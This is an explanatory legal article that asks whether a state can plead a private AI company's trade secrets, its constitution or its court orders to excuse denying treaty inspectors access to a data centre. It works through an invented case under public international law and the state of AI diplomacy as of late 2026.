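# Can a state plead private companies' rights to excuse refusing treaty inspectors? The law applied to AI agreements

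## What is the dispute, and which rules govern it?

Treaties that limit weapons or dangerous materials often give inspectors a right to visit sites and read records, and many of those sites belong to private companies. An international agreement on AI would need the same kind of access, because companies own most of the large data centres, the models they train there and the records of that training. A legal dispute arises when a company shuts inspectors out to protect its trade secrets, its property or its customers' privacy, and the government cites the company's rights to excuse its own failure to provide the access it promised. Whether this argument, the confidentiality plea, succeeds depends on the law of treaties, the law of state responsibility and the wording of the treaty. No AI treaty with inspection rights was in force in early December 2026, so any conclusion about AI applies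 general law to a treaty that states have yet to write.

### State A and company F

In an invented case, State A is party to an AI agreement that requires each party to give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request. Another party suspects that company F, which runs a data centre in A, has trained a model larger than the agreement allows. Its request reaches A's foreign ministry at nine on a Monday morning. That afternoon the inspectors arrive at F's gate and ask for entry to the building and for the training logs, a running record of when a training job ran, on how many chips, with what settings and with what results. F's lawyers turn them away, saying that both the machine hall and the logs contain trade secrets. The deadline passes at nine on Tuesday. A writes to the other parties that F is a private company with rights of its own and that A can do nothing.

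State A is the inspected state, the party on whose territory or under whose jurisdiction inspectors seek access. The visit is a challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice and is based on another party's suspicion.

### Why the agreement binds A and not F

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out general rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties. It defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. A consented to be bound by the agreement. F could not have joined because the agreement was open only to states.

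A duty on F to open the gate normally has to come through A's internal law, meaning its constitution, statutes, regulations and court orders. In a 1928 advisory opinion about railway officials in Danzig, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a treaty cannot, as such, create rights and duties for private persons. It added that the states concluding a treaty may intend to adopt rules that their national courts will enforce for or against individuals. In some countries the constitution lets courts apply certain treaties directly, without a further statute, but even there the treaty gets its domestic force from the constitution. The inspectors have a right against A, but unless A's internal law provides otherwise, they have no right against F and cannot obtain a warrant or call in the police on their own authority.

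The second body of law governs what follows when a state breaks its promise. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set it out in 2001 in its Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as law binding on all states. Under the Articles, a state breaches an international obligation when its conduct does not match what the obligation requires. The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's. This includes the acts of ministries, police forces, legislatures and courts, but ordinarily not those of a private company.

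A may still be responsible even though F did the refusing, because a state's conduct includes failing to act. The other parties need not show that F's refusal was A's act. They can point to A's own failure to provide the access it owed at nine on Tuesday. How strong that argument is depends on what sort of promise A made.

If the agreement reads "each party shall provide access within 24 hours", the natural reading is an obligation of result. A breaches it if inspectors don't get access in that time, however hard A tried, unless one of the law's narrow defences applies. If the agreement reads "each party shall take all reasonable measures to secure access", A has an obligation of conduct, which it can meet even if the inspectors never get in, provided its efforts satisfy the standard of due diligence. Suppose A's ministry had obtained a warrant by noon on Monday and sent police by three,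 but F's staff had barricaded the hall until Wednesday. A would probably be in breach under the first wording but probably not under the second. If A had only forwarded F's letter, it would have difficulty defending its conduct under either wording.

### Three meanings of "our hands are tied"

A's letter is ambiguous, and the ambiguity is useful to A, because the three things it might mean stand on very different legal footing.

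A might mean that its law forbids access. Perhaps a statute makes it a crime to reveal trade secrets to foreign officials, or a judge has granted F an injunction. In either case, A's own institutions created the obstacle, and it is part of A's legal order. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention addresses this argument by barring a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

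A might instead mean that F will not obey. Here A's law permits the inspection, and may even order it, but F has locked the gate anyway. A's plea then rests on F's behaviour rather than on a rule. The questions become whether F's conduct is attributable to A, whether A owed a result or only an effort, and what A did between Monday and Tuesday, since a law that allows entry helps A little if nobody tried to use it.

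The remaining possibility is that the treaty permits the refusal. It might exempt certain records, or allow a company to offer other proof instead of admitting inspectors. If A reads the text correctly, it has broken no promise and needs no excuse. The dispute is then about interpretation, and F's secrets matter only to the extent that the parties agreed in the treaty.

A government under pressure will tend to conflate these, and a single refusal can involve all of them. F may disobey an order because it expects a court to strike it down, while A's diplomats argue that the agreement never covered training logs. The other parties should ask A which provision of which law it relies on, because A has a weak argument if it relies on a domestic statute but may have a complete defense if it relies on a clause of the agreement.

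### What F is afraid of losing

The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, contains a widely shared definition of a trade secret, which it calls "undisclosed information". The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the relevant line of business. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A file that F leaves open to every contractor may fail the last test, however valuable it is.

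Trade secret law protects the holder against people who obtain, use or reveal the information dishonestly, such as a bribed employee or a partner who breaks a confidentiality agreement. It does not stop a rival from working out the same method independently. Information generally remains a trade secret after an official sees it under a duty of confidence. The European Union's trade secrets directive of 2016 expressly leaves in place rules that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest. Even if F is right that its logs contain trade secrets, A would still have to identify a further rule in its law that forbids an inspector to read them.

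F still has reason to worry about several kinds of loss. The model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it, and no court can reliably recover the copy. Training methods are in one way easier to leak, because a competent engineer can learn from them by reading. The logs may show which mixture of data F used, which settings worked and, perhaps as valuable to a competitor, which expensive attempts failed. Customer data is different because the secrets are partly other people's. A data centre that serves a hospital or a bank may hold patient records and account details, and F may owe its customers secrecy under contracts and privacy law, regardless of its own commercial interests.

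Not all of these losses bear on the inspection A promised. To find out whether F exceeded a limit on the size of a training run, inspectors would mainly need to know how many chips ran, for how long and on what job. They would seldom need to take the weights, and they would probably not need a bank's account records. But the logs mix the figures inspectors want with details that F has good reason to hide. Existing inspection treaties deal with similar mixtures through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. For example, some equipment may be covered, or inspectors may see only a sample of rooms.

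### Where AI agreements stood in December 2026

No government could yet have been in A's position under an AI agreement. The United States and China, the two countries whose consent would matter most, had got no further than agreeing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Their leaders agreed to this in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University.

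China and the United States took a more concrete step in September, after a three-day summit in Washington. They agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The governments announced this in separate statements, and the Chinese one was a single page with little detail. Such a channel lets one government call the other when something goes wrong. The report contains nothing about inspectors, sites or company records.

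It is less clear what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC in an interview that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The phrase deserves caution because BigGo Finance is an aggregator and Reuters' account, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not contain it. Reuters instead reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the two sides had reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", a difference that a treaty's drafters would have to settle.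 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The commitments from both summits are better seen as political than as legally binding. Informal agreements can be binding. In 1994, in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting as a binding agreement, and the Vienna Convention leaves open the possibility that unwritten agreements have legal force. A court would judge whether the states undertook legal obligations from the terms they used and the circumstances, and nothing in the reports of either summit suggests that they did. The answer hardly affects the confidentiality plea, because neither understanding, as reported, includes a promise to admit inspectors. Even if both were binding, a state that kept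 inspectors out of a company's data centre would not be breaking either one.

The Shenzhen meeting also gave little sign that such a promise was close. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent argued in the AsiaOne report that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that thinks this way has its own reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its companies' data centres, and it could cite the companies' trade secrets as a respectable ground for refusing. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

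The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its drafters meant it to be legally binding, but it was not yet in force. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) recorded on 15 May. The United States had signed, but China had not.

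Nobody was yet a party to the convention in the Vienna Convention's sense, because it had not entered into force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Even if four more signatories had ratified on the day after that register entry, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

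Even if the convention entered into force, it would not provide for inspectors to visit F either. Instead, each party would report to a conference of all the parties (Article 24) and set up or designate its own domestic oversight bodies (Article 26). According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the conference's recommendations are not legally binding, although parties should take them into account in good faith. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

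Its coverage of companies is also loose. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures, while the EU declared that it would proceed through its own AI Act. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* connects this treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's negotiation within the Council of Europe. The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of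 law.

If this convention were the only treaty that A and its accuser had joined, most of its rules might well not apply to F's training run. The closest provision would be Article 25, which requires parties to exchange relevant information about AI, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. This duty covers unreleased systems, but parties owe it only "as appropriate", and the article sets no deadline and gives no right to enter a building or read a company's logs. A could refuse to hand over F's logs and plausibly argue that it had never promised to share them.

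## Can a state rely on its own laws, constitution or courts?

In the invented case, State A might argue that its own law forbids access. It could cite its ban on revealing trade secrets to foreign officials, F's injunction or a constitutional right to property. International courts have rejected arguments of each type, though never in a case about AI. A would ordinarily be in breach whichever argument it used.

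### What Article 27 forbids

Under Article 27 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify "its failure to perform a treaty". This rule is "without prejudice to article 46", which deals with defects in the way a state gave its consent.

The rule applies to A only once the AI agreement is in force for A, and it covers all of A's internal law. The International Law Commission also used the term "internal law" in its Articles on State Responsibility, and explained that the principle covers laws and regulations adopted by any authority at any level of the state. It preferred *droit interne* as the French equivalent because that phrase covers unwritten rules as well as written ones. A therefore could not rely on a city planning rule that kept inspectors off F's site, just as it could not rely on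 an act of parliament.

The rule against using domestic law as a "justification" stops A from arguing that its statute made its failure lawful. A may still tell the other parties about the statute, for instance to explain why a warrant took a day to obtain or to show that its law already gives inspectors a right of entry. The rule also applies only if there was a "failure to perform", which depends on what the treaty required.

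The principle is much older than the Convention, and one of its earliest applications involved private companies. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other ships for the Confederacy, although Britain was neutral. Britain later argued that its law had given ministers too little power to stop the builders. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal in Geneva rejected that argument, and Britain paid the United States 15.5 million dollars in gold. State A would be in a similar position if it pleaded that no statute allowed its police to enter a data centre.

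The Permanent Court of International Justice took the same view in its first judgment, in 1923. Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship carrying munitions for Poland, pass through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to let the ship through, but Germany relied on neutrality orders it had issued during the war between Russia and Poland. The court held that such an order "could not prevail over the provisions of the Treaty of Peace", as quoted in *State responsibility*, part of the Commission's commentary on its Articles.

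Despite these precedents, the Commission's draft of the Vienna Convention did not include what became Article 27. Pakistan proposed the article in 1968, at the conference that turned the draft into a treaty. Argentina voted against it because the text did not allow for treaties that refer to the parties' constitutions. When Costa Rica ratified the Convention in 1996, it declared that it read Article 27 as covering ordinary legislation but not its constitution, and the United Kingdom objected two years later. Costa Rica's need for a declaration suggests that the article, as written, covers constitutions too.

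### Breach, and the duties that follow it

The Articles on State Responsibility split the principle between two provisions. Article 3 governs whether there is a breach. International law alone determines whether a state's act is wrongful, even if the act was lawful under the state's own law. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, this holds even where the state's own law required the act. If A's police turned the inspectors away because a criminal statute required them to, they would have acted lawfully under A's law, but A would still have broken the agreement.

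Conversely, an act can be unlawful under national law without violating a treaty. *State responsibility* recounts that a chamber of the International Court of Justice held this in 1989, in a case about an Italian mayor's requisition of an American-owned factory in Palermo. So if a judge in A later ruled that the inspectors had entered F's machine hall illegally, that ruling would not by itself show that anyone had violated the agreement.

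Once a breach has occurred, Article 32 bars the responsible state from citing its internal law to avoid its duties to end the breach, if it is continuing, and to make full reparation for the injury. The Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), acknowledges that an official may face real difficulty when domestic rules obstruct compliance. The state still has no legal defence against the other states. Governments have sometimes changed their law instead. A 1906 dispute between Japan and the United States over California's discriminatory education policies ended when California revised its legislation. Germany provided for an amendment to its 1919 constitution to meet an obligation under the Treaty of Versailles.

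A still owes access after missing the deadline on Tuesday morning. If an injunction keeps the inspectors out for a month, the breach continues for that whole month.

A treaty can soften this rule. The commentary's example is the European Convention on Human Rights, which provides for "just satisfaction", usually money, where a state's internal law allows only partial reparation. The drafters of an AI agreement could include a similar provision, but if they did not, A could not assume that one applied.

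### Why the rule binds the United States

China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. The rule in Article 27 would still bind the United States under an AI agreement with China, because it is also a rule of customary international law. Customary rules grow out of the general practice of states, where states follow that practice because they regard it as legally required. They bind states that never joined the treaty in which they appear, and Article 38 of the Convention expressly leaves room for this.

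The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that Article 27 of the Vienna Convention reflects customary international law. It had already applied the underlying principle to the United States in 1988, in a dispute over an agreement between the United States and the United Nations. The Convention covers only treaties between states, so it could not have applied even if the United States had ratified it, and the court relied instead on a 1930 opinion of its predecessor. An American government that refused inspectors could not plausibly argue that the rule in Article 27 does not bind the United States.

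### F's constitutional right to property

A's constitution might protect property, and its highest court might hold that trade secrets are property the state may not expose to foreign inspectors without the owner's consent. The authority lawyers usually cite against A is *Treatment of Polish Nationals*, a 1932 advisory opinion of the Permanent Court about Danzig, then a free city under the protection of the League of Nations. Poland complained about how Danzig treated Polish nationals and other people of Polish origin or speech, and wanted League bodies to consider whether Danzig was properly applying its constitution to Polish nationals.

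The court refused, saying that a state with a claim against another state can rely only on international law and the obligations the other state has accepted, not on the other state's constitution. Conversely, it said, a state cannot cite its own constitution against another state "with a view to evading obligations incumbent upon it".

The court did not strictly need the converse to reject Poland's argument, because Poland, not Danzig, had relied on the constitution. But if Poland could not use Danzig's constitution to add to Danzig's international duties, it would be odd to let Danzig use it to reduce them. Later lawyers have treated the passage as settled law. Tomka, a former president of the International Court of Justice, and his co-authors Howley and Proulx cite it in *International and Municipal Law before the World Court* (2015) as the plainest statement that the rule covers constitutions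 as well as statutes.

F's property right would therefore give A no defence against the other parties, however firmly A's constitution protects it. F might still have a very good defence against A in A's own courts, so A could lose both disputes.

### A trade-secret statute

The closest precedent on statutes is a dispute over the Palestine Liberation Organization's (PLO) observer mission to the United Nations in New York, which had been there since 1974. Under a 1947 agreement, the United States must not impede people whom the United Nations has invited to its headquarters on official business. In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which prohibited the PLO from having an office anywhere in the country. The Secretary of State had already said that closing the mission would violate the agreement.

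The Attorney General nevertheless decided in March 1988 that the Act required him to close it, "irrespective of any obligations the United States may have" under the agreement. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988) sets out the correspondence and includes a Justice Department official's remark to reporters that the statute governed and the government had "no choice but to enforce it". A makes much the same argument in its letter about company F.

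The agreement required the two sides to arbitrate disputes they could not settle by negotiation. The United States declined, first because it had not yet enforced the Act, and later because its case asking a federal court in New York to order the closure was pending. On 26 April 1988 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that the United States had to arbitrate. It said the United Nations did not have to try the American courts first. It also invoked the "fundamental principle of international law that international law prevails over domestic law" (quoted by Tomka and colleagues).

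The General Assembly had asked only about arbitration, so the court did not decide whether closing the mission would breach the agreement. The opinion is still relevant to inspections, because a duty to arbitrate and a duty to admit inspectors both require a state to submit to a procedure before anyone knows who is right. A state that could escape such a duty by passing a statute would never have to submit.

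The mission stayed open because the federal judge held in June 1988 that Congress had not clearly shown that it intended to override the agreement, and so read the Act as not applying to the mission. The government did not appeal. Judges in A might avoid a conflict with the treaty in the same way, by reading "foreign officials" in the trade-secret statute to exclude treaty inspectors. If the wording were too clear for that, A would have to amend the statute, and it would breach the treaty whenever it refused access in the meantime.

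### F's injunction

An injunction from A's own courts is a weak excuse, because a court is an organ of A, just as the ministry that signed the agreement is. A's diplomats may be telling the truth when they tell the inspectors that they cannot overrule a court, but three cases against the United States and Senegal show that the separation of powers is little help to a state.

In the first, Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death without telling them, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required, that they could contact their consulate. When the brothers raised this in the federal courts, the American rule of procedural default barred the claim because they had not raised it earlier in the state courts. Arizona executed both men in 1999, Walter in defiance of an order from the International Court of Justice.

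In its *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, that court held that the United States had committed a breach by applying the procedural default rule to the brothers, because the rule stopped them from challenging their convictions and sentences on the ground that the authorities had withheld the consular information. The court did not find that the rule itself was a breach. If the authorities withheld the information again in a case with a severe penalty, the United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence, but could choose how to do so.

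Mexico obtained a similar ruling in *Avena* (2004) for about fifty of its nationals on death row. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. Texas's highest criminal court refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. The Court accepted that *Avena* bound the United States under international law, but held that American courts could not enforce the judgment without legislation from Congress and that the president's memorandum could not replace that legislation. Texas executed José Medellín that August.

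Mexico had already asked the International Court of Justice to interpret its earlier judgment in *Avena*. In 2009 the court described the duty in that judgment as an obligation of result that the United States had to perform unconditionally, as Tomka and colleagues report. Obstacles in domestic law "cannot relieve it of its obligation". The court added that if the means the United States had chosen did not work within a reasonable time, the United States had to turn quickly to others.

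The two courts' decisions are consistent, because the Supreme Court decided which American institutions had the power to carry out the judgment, while the International Court decided what the United States owed Mexico. The same split could arise over F if A is a federation whose provinces regulate data centres and whose central government negotiates treaties. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1436th meeting* (1977), Roberto Ago, an Italian member, observed that the United States hesitated to ratify some labour conventions because its states, rather than the federal government, had authority over labour law. That hesitation is sensible, since a federal government has more options before it consents to a treaty than after.

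Mexico won its case, but Medellín was executed anyway. This shows the main practical weakness of Article 27, which stops a state from using its own law as an excuse but does not make it comply. Parties that want to see F's training logs this week, rather than win a judgment about them in four years, would need other tools as well.

The judgment in *Belgium v. Senegal* is closer still to F's injunction, because national courts had ruled directly on whether the state could do what the treaty required. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then took refuge in Dakar. The Convention against Torture obliged Senegal to submit his case to its prosecuting authorities or extradite him. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), the Senegalese courts held in 2000 and 2001 that they had no jurisdiction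 over the alleged crimes. In 2005, when Belgium asked for Habré's extradition, the Dakar Court of Appeal held that he had immunity as a former head of state. Senegal passed the legislation it needed in 2007 and amended its constitution in 2008, but had still not put him on trial when Belgium sued in 2009.

In *Obligation de poursuivre ou d'extrader* (2012), Senegal maintained before the International Court of Justice that it had never meant to avoid its obligations. The court held that, under Article 27, Senegal could not justify its breach by invoking its courts' rulings of 2000 and 2001, or the fact that it had not passed the necessary legislation until 2007. Nor could it justify the breach by lack of money. The court found that Senegal had been obliged to take all the necessary measures as soon as possible, particularly after the first complaint in 2000, and ordered it to submit the case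 for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré.

The Senegalese judges may well have applied Senegalese law correctly. They lacked jurisdiction because the legislature had not given it to them, and Senegal was responsible for the legislature too. (Senegal also pointed to a ruling by a West African regional court. The International Court held that this did not affect its duty, but a ruling of that sort comes from another treaty and raises separate questions.)

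Suppose that at four on Monday afternoon a judge in A forbids entry to F's data centre for two weeks while F argues its case. The ministry has to obey, but A is still in breach at nine on Tuesday, because the judge's order and the ministry's obedience are both conduct of A. By analogy with the 2009 ruling on *Avena*, A would have to look for another route at once, such as an urgent appeal or a new statute, rather than wait for the two weeks to pass. The outcome would be less certain if the agreement required only reasonable efforts, since a government that had fought the injunction might have done enough.

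### Could A argue that it never validly agreed?

Article 46 of the Vienna Convention is the one exception that Article 27 mentions. It lets a state invalidate its consent to a treaty because the consent violated its internal law on competence to conclude treaties, but only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be "objectively evident to any State" acting in good faith and in line with normal practice.

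A case might qualify if A's constitution requires parliament to approve treaties, parliament publicly votes the AI agreement down, and the president ratifies it anyway. Arguments based on less obvious defects tend to fail. In a 2002 case between Cameroon and Nigeria, Nigeria argued that a boundary declaration signed by its head of state in 1975 was invalid because its Supreme Military Council had never approved it. The International Court of Justice agreed that rules on authority to sign treaties are fundamentally important, but it found no manifest violation because Nigeria had not properly publicised the limit and other states normally assume that a head of state has authority to sign. States have no general duty to keep up with each other's constitutional law.

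F's rights seldom affect who may conclude treaties for A. A right to property or to trade secrecy limits what A may do to F. Nikolai Ushakov, the Soviet member of the International Law Commission, made this distinction in the Commission's 1977 debate, saying that Article 27 deals with performing a valid treaty, whereas Article 46 deals with competence to conclude one.

Some constitutions forbid the government to conclude any treaty that violates fundamental rights. Under such a clause, F's lawyers could argue that its property right limits the government's power to make treaties. This is the best version of the argument, but A would still have to show that the violation was obvious to outsiders when A consented to the treaty. If A's own judges need two weeks to decide whether an inspection of training logs infringes F's property, a foreign government could hardly have been expected to recognise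 the violation.

A successful plea under Article 46 would invalidate A's consent to the treaty, so A cannot use it to excuse a single refusal and otherwise carry on as before. Under Article 44, the defect normally affects the whole treaty. A could confine it to the inspection clause only if that clause were separable, if the other parties had not treated it as an essential basis of their consent, and if keeping the rest in force would not be unjust. Inspection is likely to be essential in an arms control or AI agreement, so A would probably lose its right to inspect everyone else's data centres along with its duty to open its own.

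A can also lose the argument entirely if it delays. Under Article 45, a state may no longer rely on the defect if, after learning the facts, it has expressly accepted the treaty as valid or acquiesced in it through its conduct. Two years of sending its own inspectors abroad under the agreement would probably count against A.

### What Article 27 leaves open

The other parties have to show that the agreement itself requires A to give access to the particular room or file. They cannot win by citing Article 27 alone, because it does not determine what A promised.

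A treaty may also make internal law relevant. The International Law Commission gives the example of a rule that requires a state to treat foreigners as its own law treats nationals. Whether the state has complied with that rule depends partly on whether it followed its own law. Some inspection treaties similarly let a state take its constitutional obligations into account when it grants access. A state that relies on such a clause is invoking the treaty, so Article 27 does not prevent it from doing so.

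The scope of the reference to internal law is then a matter of interpretation, and a state can easily overstate it. Costa Rica did so in a case that the International Court of Justice decided in 2015. It had built a road along its border with Nicaragua without first carrying out an environmental impact assessment. Costa Rica pointed out that international law leaves the content of such assessments to each state's legislation, and that its own law contained an exemption for emergencies. As Tomka and colleagues explain, the court accepted that national law could determine what an assessment had to contain, but not whether the state had to carry one out. An AI agreement might provide that inspections take place "in accordance with the procedures of national law". On the same reasoning, A could insist on a warrant and an escort, but it would find it much harder to argue that its law could rule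 out the inspection.

Article 27 does not override internal law inside the state, so it does not repeal A's trade-secret statute or lift F's injunction. An official who let the inspectors in against a court order could go to prison for contempt. Each country decides what rank treaties have in its courts. In 1988 the US Attorney General told the PLO that Congress may override treaties for the purposes of domestic law, and in 2015 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the legislature may pass a statute that conflicts with an earlier treaty. Neither position relieves the state of its obligation to the other parties.

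### When a constitutional court refuses to yield

The most serious challenge to this comes from courts that believe no international obligation can override certain constitutional rights. Italy is the leading example. Its courts had allowed victims of Nazi crimes, including forced labourers and relatives of massacre victims, to sue Germany for compensation. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity from the jurisdiction of foreign courts by allowing these suits, and Italy passed a law requiring its judges to drop such cases.

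The Italian Constitutional Court struck that law down in October 2014, in judgment 238/2014. It held that the rule of immunity could not take effect in Italian law to the extent that it denied victims of war crimes and crimes against humanity any access to a judge. The court reasoned that the right to judicial protection was one of the constitution's supreme principles, which a judgment of the International Court of Justice could not displace.

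The argument for constitutional limits on treaties has some force. If a treaty could override any constitutional right, ministers could use treaties to gain powers that voters and judges had denied them. Other governments know that constitutional democracies have such limits, so they cannot be entirely surprised when a court enforces one. Customary international law also depends on what states do, including how their courts rule, so enough judgments like Italy's might eventually change the rule on immunity.

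But the Constitutional Court decided only what Italian judges should do. It treated the International Court's reading of the immunity rule as authoritative between states and did not claim to release Italy from its obligations to Germany. In April 2022 Germany sued Italy again in The Hague, because Italian courts were still hearing claims and German state property in Rome faced forced sale. The next day the Italian government issued a decree that left the constitutional principle in place and set up a fund, paid for by Italy, to compensate the victims.

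Company F would have a weaker case than the Italian victims did. The victims wanted a court to hear their claims over atrocities and had no other effective remedy, whereas F wants to protect commercial information, which A could protect in part by limiting what inspectors see. The argument about changing custom also does little to help A, because its duty to admit inspectors comes from an agreement it chose to join. A's constitutional court might still rule for F, and A's officials would have to respect the ruling. A would then have to amend its constitution, persuade the other parties to change the agreement, withdraw if the terms allowed it, or remain in breach.

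## When does a company's refusal become the state's own breach?

State A's letter may mean only that F, a private company, will not obey, even though A's law permits the inspection or at least does not forbid it. A can still be in breach, either because F's ties to the government make its refusal count as A's own act, or because A failed to do what it promised to do about companies that refuse. The other parties will usually find A's failure easier to prove than F's ties.

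### When F's refusal is A's act

F's refusal is not ordinarily attributable to A, even if F is registered in A, pays tax there and has all its staff there. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001), international law could in theory hold a state responsible for everything its nationals, residents and companies do. It does not, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

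The exceptions are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which are influential in practice. The United Nations counted 154 occasions up to January 2010 on which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles or the commentaries. Four of the exceptions could matter to an AI developer.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. If the data centre belongs to A's army or to a ministry's research institute, a refusal to admit inspectors is A's refusal, even if the institute was doing commercial work at the time. A cannot avoid responsibility by declaring in a statute that the institute is independent of the government if it in fact acts as a government organ.

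Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise some governmental authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with its own police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. Most AI developers have no such powers. But suppose A's law made F the official keeper of a national register of large training runs. If F refused to show inspectors the register, the refusal would count as A's, even if the ministry had told F to cooperate, because under Article 7 a body that disregards its instructions still acts for the state. F's refusal to show its own training logs would probably remain private. The same reasoning would apply to private auditors if A gave them legal power to certify other companies' compliance.

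Article 8 concerns private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct in dispute. The article can apply to state-owned developers, but ownership alone is not enough. The International Law Commission starts by treating a state-owned company as legally separate from the state. It cites a case in which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state-owned Iranian oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its control to achieve a particular result.

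If state A owns all of company F, but F's managers turn the inspectors away on their own lawyers' advice, the refusal is probably not A's under Article 8. If a minister tells F's chairman to keep the inspectors out, the refusal is A's, even if A owns no shares in F.

Without evidence that the government told F to refuse, such as a telephone call, the other parties would have to prove that it controlled the refusal, and the test is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for violations by the contras, rebels it had financed and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government, only if it had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later applied a looser test of overall control to an armed group, but the International Court kept its own test in 2007. Under that test, the facts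 that a government pays for F's chips, sits on its board and buys most of its output would show considerable influence over F, but would not by themselves prove that the government controlled the refusal.

Governments sometimes steer companies through informal advice, which officials call administrative guidance, and the International Law Commission treats the guidance itself as clearly attributable to the state. If A's ministry had circulated a note urging developers to "consider their legal position" before admitting inspectors, the note would be A's act even though F made the decision to refuse them. Whether sending the note breached the agreement would be a separate question, but it would be hard to reconcile with performing the agreement in good faith.

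Finally, a state can adopt private conduct afterwards. Article 11 applies if the state acknowledges the conduct and makes it its own, which takes more than approval. A has not done this in its letter to the other parties, where it reports F's refusal and disclaims any power over it. But if A's president announced that F's data centre would stay closed until the other parties lifted their restrictions on chip exports, and the ministries acted on the announcement, the refusal would become A's policy. A might then be responsible from Monday onwards, since the International Law Commission sees good reason to give an unequivocal adoption retroactive effect.

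Attribution matters most where A promised only reasonable efforts. If the company's refusal is attributable to A, A cannot claim to have made reasonable efforts to overcome it. A government that wants to block an inspection quietly therefore has a reason to avoid involvement with the company, and the other parties have a reason to examine what the government failed to do.

### The Tehran embassy

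On 4 November 1979 militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice did not have enough evidence that the militants had acted for Iran in the initial attack. It still held Iran responsible from the first day, because treaties on diplomatic and consular relations required Iran to protect the embassy.

The court's 1980 judgment rested on four findings: the Iranian authorities knew their obligations, knew from the embassy's calls that it urgently needed help, had the means to act, and did nothing. Iran had protected the embassy before, which counted against it. When an armed group seized the embassy in February 1979, the authorities returned it to the Americans the same day. On 1 November, three days before the attack, they protected it during a large demonstration.

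Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States. The International Law Commission quotes the court's finding that this decision turned the occupation and the detention of the hostages "into acts of that State". Iran was responsible at first for its own inaction and later for the occupation itself.

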